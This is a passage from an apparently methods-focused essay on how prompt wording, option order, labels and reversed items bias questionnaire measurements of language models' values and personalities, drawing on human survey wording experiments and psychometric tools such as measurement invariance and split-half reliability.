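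Taking the majority answer over all 32 prompts brought the share of choices for one of the two sets to 50.01% for GPT-4 and 50.06% for Llama 3.1. Since Brucks and Toubia had filled the sets at random, 50% is the correct result. But the design would also produce 50% for a model whose choices did not depend on the countries, because each set appears first, and with each label, equally often. Brucks and Toubia acknowledge this, noting that a coin flip is unbiased but inaccurate. In a further experiment with single words, averaging also improved accuracy, which they judged by a rough automatic measure of similarity.

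Their results show why the features have to be crossed. GPT-4 chose the first option 73% of the time when the labels were symbols, but only 54% of the time when they were letters. Suppose a researcher lists set X first in all the prompts with symbols and second in all the prompts with letters. X comes first in exactly half the prompts, yet a model with no preference between the sets would choose it in about $(73 + 46)/2 \approx 60\%$ of cases. Balancing the order within each type of label brings the rate back to 50%.

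If averaging over every architecture is too much work, Brucks and Toubia advise researchers to balance at least the order and the labels. That is reasonable for their task, in which the model chooses between two named sets and neither answer is affirmative. It isn't enough for questions about approval or agreement. By the calculation above, it would leave a bias of −0.70 in Sonnet 4.5's yes/no answers and +0.42 in Luna's answers with letters. A values study also needs to reverse its questions or have the model choose between two described courses of action, as Scherrer and colleagues did in two of their three question forms.

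A press release on the research, Columbia Business School's *No Matter the Question, ChatGPT wants to be First* (2025), gives looser advice. It recommends combining "multiple, differently worded prompts", which a reader could follow by writing a hundred paraphrases without controlling anything else. The remaining bias would then depend on how many prompts ask whether the model approves and how many ask whether it opposes. With exactly 50 of each, the bias is zero. If 80 ask whether it approves and 20 whether it opposes, 60% of the bias remains, or −0.42 for Sonnet 4.5's word pull. If the researcher tosses a coin for each prompt, the remaining bias will typically be about $0.70/\sqrt{100} = 0.07$ in either direction.

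Balancing prompts this way doesn't require more of them. A researcher with a hundred rewordings could assign 25 to each of the four combinations of verb and printed order. This cancels a constant bias as well as running all 400 prompts would, but it measures each bias less precisely because the groups also differ in wording. The researcher needs the full set only to find out how a particular rewording interacts with the verb or printed order.

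The method works because order, labels and direction have known opposites. Every prompt with "yes" first has a counterpart with "yes" last, and the researcher knows before running either that the difference shouldn't matter. A rewording of the tradition item whose meaning has shifted towards obedience has no such counterpart. Crossing it with every instruction and option order would give a very precise estimate of how much it changes the answer, but Schwager and colleagues' formula would count that change as an artifact, even if the model was correctly answering a different question.

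## Using patterns of answers to detect a change of meaning

Checks on the text can miss a change of meaning, and a balanced design can measure the effect of such a change without identifying it. Answers from many respondents can help reveal it. If a rewording changes the question, people and most models should react in the same way. "People must keep the customs their parents taught them" is a stronger claim than the same sentence with "should", so nearly everyone should agree with it less. A typing error or an unusual synonym gives people little reason to change their answer, and its effect should vary between models.

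### Three models and four wordings

Suppose three models answer four wordings of the tradition item on a 5-point scale, each time in a new conversation:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Model B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.25 |
| Model C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.25 |
| Mean of the wording | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.25 |

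Wording 4 raises every answer by one point. Averaging over all four wordings keeps the models in the same order and one point apart, but it raises each model's score 0.25 above its average on the other three. Model B would be neutral without wording 4, but seems to lean slightly towards tradition when it is included. The error would still be 0.25 in a larger bank if a quarter of the wordings had the same fault.

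The same models could also produce this pattern:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Model B | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.00 |
| Model C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| Mean of the wording | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.00 |

With only wording 2, a study would place A above B, and with only wording 4, it would find B as traditional as C. The deviations cancel across the models and within each model's mean, so if they are errors, pooling gives sensible scores.

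To separate the two patterns, a researcher calculates how far each wording moves all the models together, $g_w$, and what is left over for each model, $c_{mw}$:

$$g_w = \bar y_{\cdot w} - \bar y, \qquad c_{mw} = y_{mw} - \bar y_{m\cdot} - g_w$$

Here $\bar y_{\cdot w}$ is the mean answer to wording $w$, $\bar y_{m\cdot}$ is the mean answer of model $m$, and $\bar y$ is the mean of the whole table. When wording 4 raises every model's answer, its $g$ is 0.75, the $g$ of each other wording is −0.25, and every $c$ is zero. When the deviations cancel, every $g$ is zero, and model A's $c$ values are 0, 1, 0 and −1.

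The calculation doesn't show which wording is faithful. The numbers would be identical if wording 4 were the original and the other three were paraphrases that had all changed its meaning in the same way. If all four had changed the intended meaning equally, every $g$ would be zero.

Three models are also too few to rule out coincidence. If each model moves up or down at random, all three move in the same direction a quarter of the time, so 100 faithful rewordings would cause about 25 false alarms. With ten independent models, the expected number of false alarms is about 0.2.

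### Why the pattern can mislead

Developers train models on overlapping text and teach them to follow instructions in similar ways, so several models can share a habit. For example, if most of the models tend to answer "yes" to yes/no questions, rewording a statement as a yes/no question will shift their answers in the same direction even though the content has not changed.

The opposite error is also possible, because a change of construct can move models' answers in different directions. Suppose a rewording shifts an item from tradition to obedience. Model A values obedience more than tradition and goes from 2 to 4, B values both equally and stays at 3, and C goes from 4 to 2. The mean for the wording is still 3, so the change looks like a reaction to surface form. Comparing means detects changes of strength, such as "must" for "should", more easily than changes of construct.

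The leftover deviations can help detect a change of meaning. If several rewordings have shifted in meaning toward obedience, the same models should deviate in the same direction on each of them, and scores on a separate set of obedience items should predict which models deviate this way. There is no reason to expect reactions to odd words to follow that pattern.

The end of the scale can also hide a shared shift. If a rewording raises every other model's answer by a point, a model that already answers 5 will stay at 5 because it can't go higher. The table will then show a difference between models that comes only from the scale's limit.

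### Wording experiments with people

Survey researchers test wordings with a split ballot. They divide a sample at random and give each half a different wording, so any difference in answers beyond chance comes from the wording.

In a classic experiment that Rugg published in 1941, 75% of Americans would "not allow" public speeches against democracy, but only 54% would "forbid" them, according to CBS News, even though the two answers have the same practical result. Rugg's explanation, quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, is that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more apparent.

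A response bias towards "no" could also produce a gap in this direction, because people opposed the speeches by answering "no" to the question about allowing them and "yes" to the one about forbidding them. If we count everyone who didn't oppose the speeches as supporting them, the method of adding and subtracting paired questions gives a leaning against the speeches of $0.75 + 0.54 - 1 = 0.29$ and a bias towards "no" of $0.75 - 0.54 = 0.21$. We can't separate this bias from the effect of the harsher sound of "forbid" using Rugg's two percentages alone.

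Some of the largest effects come from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey that asks whether the country spends too little, too much or about the right amount on various problems. *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004* (Smith, 2006) compared two wordings for each of 11 areas, using about 29,300 interviews from 15 surveys. The table gives six of the pairs. A positive difference means more people chose "too little" under the standard wording.

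| Standard wording | Alternative | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare | Assistance to the poor | −43.7 |
| Solving the problems of the big cities | Assistance to big cities | +26.3 |
| Halting the rising crime rate | Law enforcement | +10.2 |
| Dealing with drug addiction | Drug rehabilitation | +6.4 |
| The military, armaments and defense | National defense | −0.7 |
| Space exploration program | Space exploration | +0.1 |

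The welfare gap stayed between 38 and 47 points in every survey, so it wasn't caused by one unusual sample. The crime gap shrank from 12.8 points in 1984 to 4.6 in 2004. Crime was no longer rising, which made the standard wording factually wrong, and Smith suggests that more people may have noticed this. A pair of wordings can become more or less equivalent as circumstances change. Wording effects can also differ between countries. *Lack of replication or generalization?* (Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues, 2022) attributes one such effect to cultural values.

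A gap of 44 points doesn't show whether "welfare" only sounds worse or refers to something else. In *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* (1987), Smith compared how the answers to each wording related to people's other opinions. Support for "assistance to the poor" was usually more closely related to political orientation and views on redistribution than support for "welfare" was. In 1984, people who wanted more spending on welfare were less likely to say that their taxes were too high, whereas people who wanted more assistance to the poor were more likely to say so. The relationship between support for welfare and views on taxes disappeared in 1985, but Smith treats that year as an exception because the relationship appeared in four of six surveys. He concludes that people also associate "welfare" with waste and bureaucracy.

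Some researchers had explained the gap by arguing that "welfare" was a code word for race. The same comparison ruled this out, because answers to both wordings were about equally related to racial attitudes. For value items, the method would compare how each rewording correlates with other items. If a rewording of the tradition item now measures obedience instead, it should correlate more strongly with obedience items than the original does, even if the average answer hasn't changed.

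Testing a whole bank on people would take a large sample. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 1.2, a split ballot needs about 360 people per wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.25 points, but only about 23 to detect a shift of one point. For 40 items with 100 rewordings each, where every person answers one version of each item, that means about 36,000 people for the small shift and 2,300 for the large one. Researchers could test fewer people by first using several models to flag rewordings that may change the meaning, then testing only those and some unflagged ones on people.

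### Whether models react as people do

People are a useful check on models only if the two react similarly to meaning and differently to surface form. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 2,578 pairs of questions based on American opinion surveys. In some pairs, the questions differed by a change that usually affects people's answers, such as replacing "allow" with "forbid", reversing the order of the options or removing the middle option. In others, they differed by typing errors or scrambled letters, which people can ignore. Nine models answered each question 50 times at temperature 1.

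No model responded as people do to all five kinds of change that affect human answers, and every model responded to at least some of the misspellings. The test measured the average change across many questions, so the misspellings must have shifted answers in a consistent direction. If several models shared such a shift, it could look like a change of meaning in a table of models and wordings.

Training on human feedback made the models less sensitive to changes in wording that affect people's answers and more sensitive to misspellings. In settings where misspellings had a significant effect on both the base and chat versions of Llama 2, the effect was on average 81% larger in the chat versions. All nine models date from 2023 or earlier, and seven are versions of Llama 2, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

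The comparison with humans is also weak, because Tjuatja and colleagues took the expected reactions from earlier research and didn't give their modified questions to people. One published pair asks whether voting is a privilege that the law can limit if adults don't meet some requirements, or a fundamental right that nobody should forbid in any way. Someone who considers voting a right but would take it away from prisoners could say "no" to both. A model may therefore be correct to change its answer between such questions.

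Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of Lithuanian employees and had them complete the employees' workplace questionnaires. Within a single completed questionnaire, the models' answers also varied less than people's, with a standard deviation of 0.79 against 1.19. If models use less of the scale, the same change of meaning may shift their answers less than it shifts people's, so comparing the direction of a shift is safer than comparing its size.

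Switching the questionnaires between Lithuanian and English changed the models' answers by an average of 0.26 points per item. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had no English-speaking human sample, so they couldn't tell whether people's answers would have changed too. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* recommends treating language as an experimental condition instead of assuming that translations measure the same thing. The same advice applies to rewordings within one language.

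### Differential item functioning and measurement invariance

Psychologists have more formal tools for the same problem. An item shows differential item functioning if respondents with the same level of the construct answer it differently because they belong to different groups or received different forms. Measurement invariance means that the items work alike across the groups or forms. A common way to test both is to relate each answer $y$ to the respondent's level of the construct, $\eta$:

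$$y = \nu_w + \lambda_w\,\eta + e$$

The intercept $\nu_w$ is the expected answer at an average level of the construct. The slope $\lambda_w$ is how strongly the answer depends on the construct, and $e$ is error. In this invented example, $\eta$ is −1 for a model with little concern for tradition and +1 for one with a lot:

| Version of the tradition item | Intercept | Slope | Answer at −1 | Answer at +1 |
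|---|---|---|---|---|
| "should keep the customs" | 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| "must keep the customs" | 2.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| "should keep the habits" | 3.8 | 0.3 | 3.5 | 4.1 |

The "must" version has a lower intercept, so it lowers every answer by 0.6 but separates the models just as well. A researcher could still use it to compare models that all received the same versions. The "habits" version has a different slope and hardly separates the models, because it measures something they both endorse. Comparing the differences between models across versions requires equal slopes, and comparing the models' levels also requires equal intercepts.

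$\eta$ is hard to find because researchers have to estimate it from the other items, and those items must be free of the fault the researchers are looking for. If one writer's rewordings push every tradition item towards obedience, the estimated $\eta$ will also measure obedience, and the drifted versions will appear to work perfectly.

### A depression questionnaire in 67 versions

One of the most relevant tests with people concerns depression, not values. In *Keeping Users Engaged During Repeated Interviews by a Virtual Agent*, Yun, Paasche-Orlow and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT and GPT-3 reword an eight-item questionnaire that people had to answer every day for two weeks. The models produced 178 versions, and the researchers kept 67 after a psychologist ranked and filtered them. They randomly assigned 105 people to three groups of 35. The control group got the same questions every day.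 The other two groups got randomly selected rewordings, and one of them also got jokes and small talk.

Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to a questionnaire's items rise and fall together, was 0.76 for the fixed questions and 0.65 for the rewordings. With $k$ items whose average correlation is $\bar r$, the standardized form of alpha is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar r}$$

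For eight items, a fall from 0.76 to 0.65 means the average correlation drops by a third, from about 0.28 to 0.19. Yun and colleagues consider 0.65 acceptable, but the drop is considerable for rewordings that an expert had selected.

Some of the published rewordings suggest a reason. "I felt worthless" became a question about feeling like a burden to others, and "I felt depressed" became one about changes in sleep, which somebody with a new baby could report without being depressed. Feeling like a burden and changes in sleep are both signs of depression, so the versions may suit a broad score even though they aren't paraphrases. The rewordings also replaced "in the past 7 days" with periods such as the past day, or gave no period.

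The researchers then used measurement alignment, which puts several groups on a common scale and calculates how much of the difference in slopes and intercepts comes from real differences between the groups. Differences in the groups' average depression and its spread accounted for 99% of the variation in slopes and 98% of the variation in intercepts. In all three groups, the scores also correlated at 0.80 or more with a second depression questionnaire. Yun and colleagues conclude that the rewordings remained reliable and valid.

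The correlation with a separate questionnaire is good evidence that the versions as a set still measured depression. The 98% alignment result is weaker evidence than it seems. If the rewordings made all eight questions sound more serious, people would give lower answers to all of them, and the method could count this as a lower average level of depression. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so the groups' true average levels of depression should differ only by chance. But with 35 people in each group, chance differences of about a quarter of a standard deviation are normal, so a wording effect of that size would be hard to notice.

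The analysis also compared the eight question slots, each combining 7 to 11 versions. One faulty version in a slot could therefore go unnoticed, just as one bad rewording hardly changes a pooled score.

### What these methods require of a sample of models

Unlike people in a split ballot, every model can answer each wording in a new conversation without remembering the others, so researchers can compare the answers within each model. Ten or 20 models may be enough to detect a large average shift this way.

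Estimating slopes is much harder because each model counts as one respondent. With 50 models, a correlation of 0.3 between a rewording and the rest of the scale has a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.53, so it would be difficult to tell a faithful rewording from one that hardly measures the construct.

Using more models helps less if many of them are related. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, tested 244 models from 49 families, about five per family. If scores within a family correlated at 0.8 (an invented figure), the 244 models would carry about as much information as 58 unrelated ones.

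The models also have to differ on the construct. Zierahn and colleagues found that differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in personality scores, and that four of the five traits were almost indistinguishable, with correlations of at least 0.92. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) also reports that models' answers lack the structure found in people's answers to the same questionnaires. A test of invariance may then find equal slopes simply because every version measures the same general tendency. Models may differ more on other constructs, such as political opinions, but a researcher would have to show this before relying on the slopes.

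### Why agreement between halves of a bank is not enough

Researchers often check reliability by splitting a test in two and correlating the halves. With a bank of rewordings, they would randomly split each item's versions into two equal sets, calculate every model's pooled score from each set, and correlate the two scores across models.

Both halves contain any drift that the whole bank shares, so it doesn't lower their correlation even when it makes every score too high.

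If the drift affects some models more than others, it can even improve the agreement. Let $\sigma_\theta^2$ be the variance between models in the intended construct, $\sigma_s^2$ the variance from the shared drift and $\sigma_d^2$ the variance between wordings. If these are independent and each half has $h$ wordings, then, ignoring run noise, the halves correlate at

$$r = \frac{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_s^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_d^2/h}$$

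Suppose the intended construct has a variance of 0.10, the drift shared by all rewordings has a variance of 0.30, and the variation specific to each rewording has a variance of 0.36. If a bank of 100 rewordings is split in half, the scores from the two halves correlate at 0.98, but the pooled score correlates with the intended construct at only about 0.50. Without the drift, the halves would correlate at 0.93, so the drift makes the measurement look more reliable.

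Splitting the bank by direction is more informative. Meyer and colleagues correlated each respondent's average answer to original statements with their average answer to reversed ones, before flipping any scores. A real attitude should make this correlation $\rho$ negative, while a bias towards one end of the scale makes it positive. If the attitude and the bias are independent, the bias accounts for a share $(1+\rho)/2$ of the variance between respondents. For neuroticism, $\rho$ was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models, which gives shares of 9% and 84%. Across five traits, the share was 9% to 16% in people and 81% to 90% in models.

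Across 29 scales and tasks, Meyer and colleagues found a correlation of −0.95 between the share of reversed items and the models' consistency. On scales with few or no reversed items, Cronbach's alpha reached 0.85 to 0.96, which researchers would normally take as a sign that the trait was measured well. A bank of rewordings that all point in the same direction has no reversed items, so a high alpha or close agreement between its halves could come mostly from response-form bias.

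Splitting by direction can't detect a change of construct. If every original statement has drifted into being about obedience and every reversed one is about disobedience, the two halves will correlate negatively, as they would for any real attitude, but the attitude measured will be to obedience. To find this error, a researcher needs statements from outside the bank, such as versions by an independent writer or established items on obedience.

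### One dimension across 45 questionnaires

A general tendency that affects answers on many subjects can also look like a reaction to a particular rewording. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) looked for such a tendency in the answers of 50 models to 45 questionnaires, including ones on values, morality and authoritarianism. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model. The single dimension that best summarized the differences between models accounted for 47.1% of the variance in these scores, compared with 12.0% for the next dimension.

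They interpret the dimension as partly reflecting how readily a model claims to have feelings and bodily experiences. To test this, they had three raters who didn't know the hypothesis judge six properties of the items. Models high on the dimension tended to agree more with items about inner life and less with socially desirable items. Together, the six properties explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items were related to the dimension.

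The dimension may also reflect response style, since the models' answers had some common structure even on Gavagai, a questionnaire about a meaningless word. But a simple preference for high numbers can't fully explain it, because models high on the dimension agreed more with some statements about emotional overwhelm and less with some about loneliness and impulsivity. The study didn't separate original from reversed items, as Meyer and colleagues did, which would have tested this more directly.

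The 47.1% figure applies to the questionnaire scores, not to individual answers. Each score came from a single factor within its questionnaire, and a response style that affected many items could dominate that factor in many of the questionnaires. Some scores were also based on very little data. Only two models answered every item of a questionnaire on coping with stress, and the researchers entered a neutral value for the other 48.

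Another explanation, which matters for rewordings, is that the standard prompt didn't specify who was answering. One model might have answered "I often feel tense" as an AI and another as an imagined person, so the same words would have been a different question for each. When Plisiecki and colleagues told the models to answer as a typical human, disagreement between models fell on many items. A score based on those items correlated at 0.86 with the main dimension. Part of this correlation was inevitable, because both came from the same answers to the standard prompt.

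Changing "People should keep the customs their parents taught them" to "I feel it is right to keep the customs my parents taught me" could affect models in opposite ways. A model that avoids claiming feelings or parents might disagree, while a model that answers as a person might agree more strongly. These shifts could cancel out in the average across models, and the deviations of individual models would look like harmless noise. If those deviations correlated with the models' positions on the general dimension, however, the researcher would have good reason to remove the rewording or to state in every version who is answering.
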